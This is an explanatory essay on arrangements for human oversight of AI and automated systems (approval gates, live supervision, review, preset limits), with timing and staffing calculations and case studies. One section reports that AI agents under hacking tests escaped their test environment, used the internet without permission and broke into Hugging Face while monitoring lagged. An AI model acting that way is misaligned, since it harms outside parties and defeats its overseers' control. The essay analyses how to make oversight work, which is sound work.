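# Immediate human control versus scale in AI oversight: choosing an arrangement and judging whether it is real

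## The ways a human can oversee an AI system, and why the closest does not scale

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person, the overseer, can approve, stop, change or reverse what the system does. Regulators, companies and armed forces all ask for oversight, often as "a human in the loop", a phrase that covers very different arrangements. The overseer might approve every action before it happens, watch a screen while the system works, or read a log at the end of the week.

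The choice matters more now that AI systems act as well as advise. An AI agent uses a language model to carry out a task with many steps, such as searching records, writing an email or moving money, without a person directing each step. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that agents produce actions and outputs faster than their users can meaningfully review them. A person who must approve each action can stop any of them, but can approve only a limited number in a day.

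### Four places to put a person

Suppose a company has an AI agent pay its suppliers' invoices. The company could use a *gate*, so that no payment goes out until a person approves it. This is a human in the loop in the strict sense. Under *live supervision*, also called a human on the loop, payments go out by default while a person watches and can step in before a bad one takes effect. Under *later review*, a person examines payments after they have taken effect and corrects how the agent behaves from then on. With *limits set in advance*, a person decides what the agent may do (for example, no payments to a bank account added to the supplier's file this week) and revises those limits based on how the agent behaves.

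Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish these arrangements by whether the system would have produced its output without the person. They drop the spatial picture of a person "in" or "on" the loop, which does little to explain the differences. At a gate, the system would not have produced its output without the person, so her contribution is *constitutive*, a necessary link in every chain of events that ends in an output. In the other three arrangements, the process runs without her and her part is *corrective*. She can prevent, modify or override an output, or change the process behind it.

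A simple version of the test is to imagine that the overseer has gone to lunch and nobody is covering for her. Regardless of what its organisation chart shows, the company has a gate if payments wait for her to return, but not if they keep going out.

A manager whose signature the process requires is a gate even if she signs everything unread, because nothing can proceed without it. A manager who may overrule a hiring recommendation, but whose silence lets it stand, is not a gate, although computer scientists often describe him as in the loop. On Baum and Laux's account, a supervisor who watches attentively all day and never intervenes makes no causal difference to any payment that goes out. Her watching is still a safeguard, because she would have stopped a bad payment.

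Baum and Laux sort the corrective arrangements by when the person acts, and the timing decides what the person can change.

| Arrangement | Name in the causal account | If the overseer does nothing | What the overseer can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Constitutive | The action never happens | This action |
| Live supervision | Corrective, synchronous | The action goes ahead | This action, until it takes effect |
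| Later review | Corrective, asynchronous | The system carries on as before | Later actions |
| Limits set in advance | Corrective, anticipatory | The system acts within the existing limits | The range of actions open to the system |

The line between live supervision and later review depends on whether the person can act before the output takes effect, not on how much time passes. Baum and Laux therefore classify even a slow review of a whole batch as synchronous if it comes before that moment. That seems right for a batch of payments that goes to the bank at six o'clock whether or not anybody has objected. But their own illustration is "decisions released only after batch review", and if a person must release the batch, their definition of a gate fits better.

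Baum and Laux count limits set in advance as oversight only if the limits bear on a live process and a particular deployment and, above all, if somebody can inspect how the system behaves and revise them. A limit that nobody can revise is part of the design. Without these conditions, all of engineering might seem to count as oversight, because every design choice constrains what a system does later.

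One machine can be under several oversight arrangements at once. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, which is a gate. The same car picks its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it, which is live supervision. It also brakes in an emergency, far too fast for anyone to step in, though a person may be able to adjust the brakes' sensitivity beforehand. Whether a human is in the loop therefore depends on the kind of decision, both for this car and for the payment agent.

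Baum and Laux use "human overseer" in a narrower sense than the one given at the start. They reserve it for someone in a corrective position who is systematically prepared to monitor the system and able to reduce its risks substantially. Being a gatekeeper is not enough to qualify, because a gatekeeper is part of the process and so poorly placed to judge it from outside. The point about distance is a good one, but the wider sense is more useful here because someone choosing an arrangement will have a gate among the options and needs a word for the person who operates it.

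The narrower usage does show that a human's position in the causal chain guarantees very little. *Nominal oversight* exists on paper but cannot change outcomes, because the overseer lacks the time, information, attention or authority. A gate becomes nominal when the gatekeeper approves everything unread, and live supervision becomes nominal when the supervisor has no real chance to step in.

### The step from level 5 to level 6

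The best-known scale of automation includes the break between a gate and live supervision but does not mark it. It comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), on the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The scale's ten levels run from level 1, where the person does everything without help, to level 10, where the computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

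Baum and Laux quote the two middle levels of the ten-level scale, as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated it in 2000. At level 5 the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves". At level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". If the person says nothing, the computer does not act at level 5 but does at level 6. Baum and Laux call the approval requirement a gate and the veto window a switch.

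The scale ranks arrangements by how much authority the machine has, and by that measure levels 5 and 6 do belong next to each other. With an alert overseer and a generous veto period, they may lead to the same decisions day after day. The results differ when the overseer is ill or distracted, or has forty other cases open. Work then stops at level 5 and somebody complains, whereas at level 6 it continues, and there may be no outward sign that oversight is missing.

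### Where the words came from

This vocabulary comes from several fields, which helps to explain why people talk past one another. Sheridan and Verplank worked on supervisory control, the study of machines that run themselves for short stretches while a person monitors them and sometimes takes over or reprograms them. The debate over autonomous weapons then popularised the term "loop". Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into those that fire only on a human command (in the loop), those that fire under an operator who can override them (on the loop) and those that fire with no human input (out of the loop). It classed some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because it considered the supervision too limited to count. In machine learning, the human in the loop may be an annotator who labels the examples that a model is least sure about. She improves the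 model but may have no power to stop anything it does. Mitchell and colleagues also trace the vocabulary to aviation, and argue that the user of an AI agent has inherited the human's duties from all these fields: preventing accidents, authorising consequential actions and supplying material for further training.

The US Department of Defense defines its own terms in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a January 2023 directive. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself, but is designed so that operators can step in "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article, roughly matches these to "in the loop" and "on the loop". The definitions may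 change, since the White House told the Pentagon in a memorandum to review and update the directive within 90 days.

Just Security also gives an example of how little a system's hardware determines the way humans oversee it. Anduril has marketed its Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission by themselves, as having an operator on the loop. But according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, the operator still makes the final decision on whether to engage. The drones can work under live supervision, but their users require human approval before an engagement.

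### Oversight and control

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes oversight from control and uses "supervision" for the two together. Control is operational: it works before or during the system's operation and aims to prevent failures. Oversight either happens afterwards or belongs to policy and governance, and it detects failures, remedies them or gives people reasons to avoid future ones. By these definitions, gates and software-enforced limits are control, while later review is oversight. Live supervision combines the two, since the person watching the payments is doing oversight until she presses the stop button, which is control.

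Most people don't separate oversight from control. The EU's AI Act treats the power to intervene as part of human oversight, and this everyday usage is too well established to change. The distinction is still useful because, as Manheim and Homewood conclude from it, oversight can prevent harm only where some control is available. For example, an alarm can't prevent harm if the person who receives it has no way to stop the payment.

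Manheim and Homewood also concede that the classification can depend on where one draws the system's boundary. An inspector at the end of an automated production line may count as overseeing the line, or as a human in the loop of a larger system that includes her. They leave this decision to management, and ask it to write down which role the inspector has and what she is there to achieve. A buyer or auditor could reasonably ask to see that document.

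### Two conditions

To stop individual harmful actions, an arrangement has to satisfy one condition about time and another about workload.

The time condition requires the overseer's *response time* to be shorter than the *intervention window*. Response time is how long the overseer takes to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and make the intervention work. The intervention window runs from the first sign that an action is wrong to the last moment when someone can still prevent the harm. One way supervision fails, according to Manheim and Homewood, is that harm occurs before a person can understand the problem and react. Their extreme case is a car's fuel injection, where no human could take part in real time.

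A human supervisor can intervene until the harm occurs, which may be well after the action. The Pentagon's definition of an operator-supervised weapon likewise refers to damage rather than the moment of firing. Some bank fraud gets past real-time checks, as Manheim and Homewood note, but is discovered soon enough for the bank to reverse the transaction. A person who can still recall the money is exercising live supervision, even though it has left the account.

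The workload condition is that cases must arrive no faster than the overseers can handle them. A "case" is anything that reaches a person for a decision, which may be every action the AI system takes or only a few. If *a* cases arrive each hour, each takes *h* hours of an overseer's time, and *n* overseers are on duty, then *a* × *h* must be no greater than *n*.

Under live supervision, overseers who have too many cases to review will soon respond too late as well. Cases queue up, and the time to stop a bad action runs out before anyone looks at it. At an approval gate, the queue delays the work instead, unless reviewers keep pace by approving without much attention, a habit that Mitchell and colleagues discuss as "approval fatigue".

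A gate satisfies the time condition by making the system wait for approval before it acts. The action can't cause harm until someone approves it, so a reviewer can take five minutes or an hour to decide. But this closest form of oversight does not scale, because every action needs its own review. If the agent does twice as much, the company needs twice as much reviewing.

(A gate holds up the system and not the world. A car that asked permission before an emergency stop would have hit something by the time the answer came. Human Rights Watch describes the operator of Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, as having to decide at once whether to give the command to fire. That is a gate, and the rocket keeps coming while the operator thinks.)

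Live supervision takes less labour per action, provided the overseer spends time only on the payments that look wrong. This requires some way to make bad payments stand out, and the overseer has to deal with them while they can still be stopped. Later review is too late to stop the action being reviewed and aims to protect the next ones. A person can review a sample without time pressure, and this approach suits harms that the organisation can tolerate a few times or put right afterwards.

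Limits set in advance need no human time per action, so they keep working at volumes and speeds that a person could not handle. Manheim and Homewood say that such control can be the only viable strategy when the system is too fast or human involvement too expensive, but that it can be harder to ensure than having a person review and approve the output. Someone has to foresee the situations in which the limits must hold, and an agent in a changing environment will meet some that nobody foresaw.

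### The payment agent in figures

The payment agent is an invented example with round figures. It makes 12,000 payments in a ten-hour working day. Of these, 12 are wrong, and each wrong payment costs the company €2,000 unless somebody stops or recalls it. Reviewing one payment takes a person 90 seconds and costs €1. The company can recall a payment within 30 minutes of sending it, and after that the money is gone. Those 30 minutes start even if nobody has seen a sign of trouble yet, so the intervention window for a given payment may be much shorter.

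## Working out how long a human has to intervene

Whether thirty minutes is enough time to recall a payment depends on when the first sign of trouble appears and how long a person then takes to act on it, and a company can measure both.

The intervention window usually has a clear end, such as the moment a bank stops accepting recalls. The start is easier to get wrong, because the window opens at the first sign of trouble, even if nobody has seen it. If the company instead starts the clock when an overseer opens an alert, it leaves out the hours the alert sat unread.

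Some harms have no single deadline. A faulty trading system may lose money for as long as it runs, so a late intervention still prevents the rest of the loss. The useful figure is then the harm caused by each minute of delay.

Response time has several parts. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, break down the job of taking over from a car that is driving itself. The driver perceives a signal, makes sense of it, chooses a response, gets her hands and feet back to the controls, and then steers or brakes. For overseers in general, four steps are enough:

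- Noticing lasts from the first sign until someone who can intervene knows about it.
- Understanding means working out what is going wrong and how bad it is.
- Deciding includes getting anybody else's permission.
- Acting lasts until the intervention has worked, so it includes a car's braking time and any network delay.

An overseer can sometimes pause the system first and investigate afterwards, which makes sense if a pause does little harm.

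### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and an inward-facing camera. The times below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

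| Time relative to impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 seconds before | The operator looks down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone |
| 5.6 seconds before | The radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 1.2 seconds before | The software registers an emergency, but holds back braking for a second and gives no alert |
| About 1 second before | The operator looks back at the road |
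| 0.2 seconds before | An alert sounds |
| 0.02 seconds before | The operator begins to steer |
| 0.7 seconds after | The operator brakes |

The time to intervene was only a fifth of a second from the alert, too short for anyone to act, but 5.6 seconds from the radar's first detection of the pedestrian. Some of those 5.6 seconds would have been needed for braking. By the NTSB's figures for speed and distance, the car was roughly 108 metres from the point of impact at that first detection. At the deceleration the local police calculated, hard braking would have stopped it in about 22 metres. That leaves a little over four seconds to notice the pedestrian, understand the danger, decide to brake and reach the pedal.

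A person might not have seen her as early as the radar did, but the NTSB's investigators concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact. They found the road considerably more visible at night than it looks in the car's video.

The operator could have disengaged the software at once by braking, steering, accelerating or pushing down a red knob. But nearly all the time she had to intervene passed before she noticed that she needed to. She began to steer within about a second of looking up, which was too late to change anything.

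The operator often looked down like this. She did so for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. If a hazard had appeared at a random moment, there was about a one-in-three chance she would have been looking away. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, and listed among the contributing factors Uber's failure to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works.

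### Why the average misleads

Researchers have measured how quickly drivers take over in hundreds of experimental conditions. Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies and found an average take-over time of 2.72 seconds. The averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with the longest in an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. The overall average appears to leave enough time to take over in a case like Tempe, where about four seconds were available.

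The average takeover times in these driving studies are less reassuring than they look. They measure the time from an alert or visible hazard to the driver's first intervention, and they leave out drivers who never responded. Nearly all of the studies used simulators. Drivers were also about a second faster on their second takeover than on their first, but a real emergency tends to come without practice. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds.

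Zhang and colleagues found that an alert cut the average take-over time by 0.58 seconds, and a newer meta-analysis of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, links alerts to a much larger reduction of 64.7%. But an alert can help a person notice a problem sooner only if it arrives early enough, and in Tempe it arrived when the car was about to hit the pedestrian.

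The bigger problem with an average is that it doesn't describe the slowest people or the worst days. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports that take-over times are typically skewed to the right, with most drivers clustered at the fast end and a minority taking far longer. A time allowance based on the average will be too short for that minority. In one experiment the paper cites, young drivers talking on the phone in dense traffic took 3.66 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.24 seconds. The average driver in that group could have stopped the Tempe car. A driver one standard deviation slower would have needed 4.9 seconds and hit the pedestrian, though perhaps at a lower speed.

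Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that collision risk depends on the outliers and that a meta-analysis of averages, like theirs, can't establish what time allowance would be safe. Anyone buying a system based on its overseers' average response time should also ask for the slowest cases, including those in which nobody responded.

Liang and colleagues propose setting the time allowed for each take-over by predicting how long the driver will need and adding a buffer. But they find that outcomes get worse when this time is unnecessarily long. One study in their review warns that drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm, so an early warning gives an overseer more time to intervene only if the overseer believes it.

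Take-over times also leave out most of the acting step. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) examined 2,031 real take-overs in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of them, the car came closer to a collision in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five, measured by the time left before impact at the current closing speed. When drivers braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after the switch to manual control. Some of this follows from how Wang and Zhou chose the cases, since a car that is closing on another will keep closing until the brakes take hold, but an overseer still has to allow for that time.

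### When nobody could intervene

Suppose the first sign in Tempe had come 1.2 seconds before impact, when the software registered an emergency. Stopping from the car's speed takes about two seconds even with instant, hard braking. The fastest average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' collection would have left half a second for braking, so no live supervisor, however alert, could have prevented the collision.

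A driver also has no time to veto emergency braking that is unnecessary, such as when a car brakes hard for a plastic bag. As Baum and Laux point out, people can only adjust the brakes' settings beforehand.

Uber's engineers had made choices of this kind. Worried about false alarms, they had the software wait a second before it responded to an emergency. They also limited how hard it could brake. If braking within that limit could not avoid a collision, the software would only sound an alert and begin to slow the car gradually. Uber had also deactivated the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. This left the operator as the main safeguard in the situations where she had the least time to intervene.

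After the crash, Uber changed the software to brake as hard as its limit allowed even when braking could only lessen the impact, and made Volvo's system available again. When there is less time to intervene than any human needs to respond, the intervention has to be automatic, and people exercise their judgement by choosing its settings in advance.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

People have longer to intervene in financial trading than in a car, but Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, also ran out of time. On August 1, 2012, its order-routing software bought and sold shares that nobody had asked for, and the firm lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, describes what happened. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

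A technician had copied new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Old code on that server kept sending orders after customers' requests had been filled. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about an error in the router, and nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they came in.

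That gave Knight nearly an hour and a half to prevent the whole loss. The SEC concluded that a procedure for feeding these emails into Knight's monitoring could have prevented the day's events, though someone who opened the first email might not have understood what was coming.

Once the market opened, senior staff quickly saw a large volume of positions building up in one account. But the account collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where these came from. Their monitoring screen fell behind when trading was heavy. It also did not show the account's $2 million limit, so the person watching had to know it already.

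Knight also struggled to decide what to do. It had no procedures to guide its staff through a serious incident, so its technology team looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which activated the old code on those servers as well and made the problem worse.

Knight's faulty trading lasted about 45 minutes and cost an average of about $10 million a minute. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the loss, even if nobody had found the missing code. The SEC said that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. With such guidance, staff could have disconnected the router first and looked for the cause afterwards.

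### OpenAI's eleven days

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This time the delays lasted days. The main dates come from the technical report OpenAI published that August.

On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity in OpenAI's research environment. Staff traced the activity to one of the tests, and the on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. A month earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission. After another alert on July 5, OpenAI took an affected service offline, made some fixes, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

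The main attack began the next day and peaked between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On July 19, an alert led OpenAI to its own agents, and by July 20 it had evidence connecting them to the attack.

OpenAI therefore noticed a problem eleven days after the main attack began, and took about one more day to understand it. It stopped the tests shortly after it began investigating, but the worst of the attack had ended six days before the alert. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. Even then, the discovery was partly luck, because the July 19 alert concerned activity on OpenAI's own systems, not the attack on Hugging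 Face.

It is safer to count from July 8 than from June 27, and the result is still bad. Counting from June 27 would mean that staff noticed a sign in good time and then made the wrong decision. But stopping that run might not have prevented the later attack, since OpenAI did intervene on July 5 and was testing again two days later. OpenAI says only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

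OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags worrying activity. If the teams responding to a severe alert can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the default of June 27, when the run continued unless somebody saw a reason to stop it. The notification target does not cover the time before the monitoring detects a problem. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

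In Tempe and at OpenAI, noticing the problem took longer than all the other steps combined. At Knight, nobody acted on the warnings for about twice as long as the faulty trading lasted. A demonstration that a stop button works is weak evidence of oversight because it measures only how long the last step takes. The person judging the arrangement also needs to know how long it takes someone to notice that the button needs pressing.

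### The payment agent's 30 minutes

Suppose the payment agent sends €2,000 to the wrong account at 10:00, and the company can recall the payment until 10:30. If there was a warning sign from the start, such as a change to the supplier's account details that morning, the overseer has the full 30 minutes. If the first sign is a phone call from the supplier at 10:20, she has ten minutes. If no one discovers the mistake until the end of the month, she has none.

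Suppose that, in the first case, software immediately puts the payment on a list of alerts. Without the list, she would have to spot it among payments going out at twenty a minute. She checks the list every ten minutes, so an alert waits five minutes on average. The review still takes 90 seconds. The other figures are also invented, but a company could replace them with its own by timing a few dozen real or staged cases from the first sign to the bank's confirmation.

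| Step | Typical case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 5 minutes | 20 minutes, because the overseer is in a meeting |
| Understanding | 1.5 minutes | 10 minutes, because she has to ring the supplier |
| Deciding | 1 minute | 10 minutes, because a manager has to agree |
| Acting | 4 minutes | 6 minutes, because the bank is slow to confirm |
| Total | 11.5 minutes | 46 minutes |

If nine cases in ten are typical and one is slow, the company loses one wrong payment in ten, even though the average response takes about 15 minutes, half the window. With 12 wrong payments a day, all flagged immediately, the average loss is €2,400 a day. A report to the board might well give only the average response time and so leave out this loss.

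The slow case also shows where to spend money. An instant recall button would remove the acting step, but the total would still be 40 minutes, which is too late. An alert that rings the overseer's phone, and then a colleague's if she doesn't answer, might cut noticing to one minute and the total to 27 minutes, just inside the window. Letting her recall payments without a manager's agreement would save up to ten more minutes.

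All of this assumes that she is free when the alert arrives, since any queue of other cases adds to the wait, and that there is an early sign of the problem. If the company first learns of the problem from the supplier's call at 10:20, even the typical response is a minute and a half too slow. If a mistake surfaces only at the end of the month, a faster overseer makes no difference. The company would have to find an earlier sign or hold back the payment.

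## Working out how many people it takes

An overseer who is free when an alert arrives can usually recall a bad payment within the half hour. Whether she is free depends on how many cases reach her and how long each one takes.

If the company gates every payment, it has 1,200 cases an hour to review, each taking 90 seconds (0.025 hours). That would occupy 1,200 × 0.025 = 30 reviewers working without pause. People can't work like that, so the company has to plan for a lower *utilisation*, the share of working time spent on cases. At 80% utilisation, it needs 30 ÷ 0.8 = 37.5 reviewers, rounded up to 38.

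Those 38 people have to be at their desks at the same time, so the company must employ more than 38. Firms that run driverless vehicles employ people to help the vehicles remotely, and those people's hours give some idea of real shifts. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, one of a set of letters to the US senator Edward Markey, describes 12-hour shifts at Aurora, a driverless truck company. May Mobility's letter in the same set describes a shorter shift, with 6 hours and 55 minutes of active work. On May Mobility's hours, filling 38 desks for a ten-hour day would take 55 people, before allowing for holidays or illness.

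The calculation also depends on the 90-second figure being accurate, so whoever times the reviews has to include the difficult ones. If one payment in twenty needs a ten-minute call to the supplier, the average review takes nearly two minutes. The work would then keep 38.5 people constantly busy, and a team of 38 would fall a little further behind every hour.

### How load becomes lateness

Under live supervision, far fewer cases need to reach a person. Suppose software flags some outgoing payments and one reviewer can check 40 an hour. If 36 alerts arrive each hour, she can keep up, but many will wait a long time because they arrive unevenly. She can't work ahead during quiet spells, and when several alerts arrive together, a queue forms that she can clear by only four cases an hour.

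In the simplest model of a queue, alerts arrive at random, most reviews are short and a few are long, and the reviewer takes cases in order. If she can handle *m* cases an hour and *a* arrive, a case takes 1 ÷ (*m* − *a*) hours on average, counting the wait and the review. The share of cases that take longer than *t* hours is exp(−(*m* − *a*) × *t*), where exp is the exponential function. If she can handle 40 cases an hour and 36 arrive, the share that take longer than a 30-minute window is exp(−(40 − 36) × 0.5), or 13.5%.

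| Alerts an hour | Utilisation | Average time to finish a case | Cases taking over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 3 minutes | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 |
| 32 | 80% | 7.5 minutes | 1.8% |
| 36 | 90% | 15 minutes | 13.5% |
| 38 | 95% | 30 minutes | 37% |

From the first row to the third, the workload rises by 80% and the average time becomes five times as long. At 40 alerts an hour or more, the queue grows without limit.

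The company would do worse than the last column shows, because deciding and getting the money back add about five minutes. That leaves 25 minutes for waiting and reviewing, and at 36 alerts an hour, 19% of cases take longer. If all 12 of the day's wrong payments are among the alerts and wait as long as the others, the company loses about €4,500 a day because of these delays. To keep late cases to about 1%, the reviewer should receive no more than 29 alerts an hour, which would occupy 72% of her time.

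A second reviewer sharing the same list would cut the average time from 15 minutes to just under two. At €40 an hour, the rate implied by €1 for 90 seconds, she costs €400 a day and saves nearly all of the €4,500. Each reviewer would be idle more than half the day, and a manager who looks only at utilisation may well remove one.

Larger teams can be busier without being late. Ten reviewers who share a list of 360 alerts an hour are exactly as busy as one reviewer with 36, but a case takes them about two and a half minutes on average, because one of the ten finishes something every few seconds. (For the 38 reviewers at the gate, queueing alone would not justify 20% slack. The slack is there mainly for slow cases and for the reviewers' own sake.)

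Sharing a list smooths out bunching that happens by chance. It helps much less when a single cause sets off hundreds of alerts, such as a faulty import that changes the bank details of 200 suppliers. A lone reviewer who already gets 20 ordinary alerts an hour can handle only 20 more an hour, so she would need ten hours to clear the extra 200. The model doesn't cover this case because it assumes that alerts are independent.

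### How many systems one person can supervise

Some overseers have a fixed set of systems to look after instead of a stream of cases. The number that one person can supervise at once is her *fan-out*. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, who studied how people work with robots, estimated it by comparing how long a system can run unattended with how long it occupies the person when it needs her:

fan-out = unattended time ÷ attention time + 1

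If a coding agent works for 12 minutes and then needs three minutes of a developer's attention, she can attend to four others while the first one works. Her fan-out is 12 ÷ 3 + 1 = 5. But this requires the agents to take turns perfectly. In practice two of them will need her at once, or one will stop without her noticing.

Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell, who studied operators in charge of several drones, corrected the formula by adding this waiting time to the attention time. If each agent waits three minutes on average before the developer gets to it, her fan-out falls to 12 ÷ (3 + 3) + 1 = 3. The correction is deliberately cautious, because a waiting agent takes up none of her time and she could run more than three if she didn't mind them standing idle. She should mind if they can do damage while they wait, as drones can. The waits get longer with each system she adds, so a company has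 to measure them with the number of systems it intends to use.

Three is a common number among developers too. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 people in their research organisation who regularly run several coding agents in parallel. Eight usually ran three sessions at once, and most ran between two and four. Their maximums ranged from three to eight, apart from one person who described handing small, isolated jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud. A developer who ran five or six at a time was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine", which sounds like a utilisation close to 100%.

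Long and colleagues then built a planning tool and a dashboard that shows which agents need attention, and had 16 developers do short coding tasks with and without them. With the tools, the developers completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised one more agent at their busiest. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong. The study was small and measured control by asking people how they felt. Still, anyone who buys such a dashboard to increase fan-out should ask whether the extra agent gets any real supervision.

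Most of what the agents produce goes unread. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents that produce 34 to 47 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, while an average adult reads about five. A developer who read everything could not keep up with even one agent, so her fan-out of three depends on knowing which parts she can safely skip.

### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

Driverless taxis have much higher ratios of vehicles to people. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a fleet of 3,000 cars and about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time, or about one for every 43 cars. About half of the assistants work in the United States and half in the Philippines.

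Waymo says the assistants advise and do not drive. When a car encounters an ambiguous situation, its software sends a request, and an available assistant answers a question or suggests a path. The software can reject the suggestion, and it handles braking and collision avoidance by itself throughout. The assistant then returns to a pool and takes the next request from any car in the fleet, rather than watching a particular car or group of cars in case something goes wrong.

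An assistant who sees a car only after it sends a request is not a live supervisor. If the car waits for her answer, the request works as a gate on that one manoeuvre. The gate is unusual because the car can also resolve the request itself. Waymo wrote in its letter to Markey that the software settles the "vast majority" of requests before an assistant replies.

Other firms draw the line between advising and driving in slightly different places. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained assistant prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but it told Markey in February 2026 that nobody had used the tool outside training. Tesla said in its letter that its operators can take direct control as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour. Even at that speed, this is remote driving, and it occupies one person for as long as it lasts.

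Whether one assistant is enough for 43 cars depends on how many requests the cars send and how long each one takes. By the fan-out formula, each car would have to run unattended for 42 times as long as it needs attention. If a request occupied an assistant for 30 seconds, a car could send one about every 21 minutes, provided that no car ever had to wait.

Waymo's other figures set an upper limit on human help per ride. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. Waymo provides more than 400,000 rides a week, so that is at most 106 seconds per ride on average. The actual amount could be far lower, so the figures are consistent with cars that need help on nearly every trip and with cars that hardly ever do.

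### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant for confirmation before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited so long for answers that they added to the congestion.

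The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reports 1,593 stoppages among just over 800 cars that entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., about two for each car. Wang (2026) adds, in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*, that each stoppage lasted at least two minutes. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority counted at least 63 cases in which people had to go out and retrieve cars. Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

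Waymo's hotline for emergency services also had a queue. The city's dispatchers called it 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

The stoppages averaged about 145 an hour over those 11 hours. If 70 assistants were on duty, as in February, that is roughly two an hour each. This average understates their workload at the busiest times, because the load was uneven and requests that an assistant answered quickly don't show up as stoppages. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told a city hearing in March 2026 that the cars had coped early on, but that requests increasingly overloaded the system as the blackout continued into the evening. A large pool of assistants was probably enough on ordinary days, when cars need help for unrelated reasons, but in the blackout hundreds of cars had the same problem at once.

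This kind of backlog can also make itself worse. Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing one might depend on first freeing another. He had seen other firms in the industry with poor systems for sorting and reassigning requests when there are too many for the staff available, and he suspected that this could make delays longer than a staff shortage alone would. He was speculating, but Waymo has since told the city that it now has a triage system.

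Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. Waymo suspended it that evening. At the hearing, the company said it had waited because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations.

Waymo introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment, and after the blackout it began revising them to fit its current scale. It also started giving the cars information about power outages so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. The checks probably made sense for a small fleet, but as the fleet grew and each car stayed just as cautious, more cars might need an assistant at the same moment. Sending fewer cases to people would reduce that demand,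 but whether it is safe depends on how well the cars judge those junctions alone.

Another way is to slow the system down when its overseers can't keep up. Zoox, a robotaxi company, told Markey in a letter that it monitors in real time how busy its assistants are. When they have too much to do, it can bring in more staff, move requests to another centre or make fewer robotaxis available. Making fewer robotaxis available matters most in a citywide emergency, when every centre may be busy and extra staff take time to arrive.

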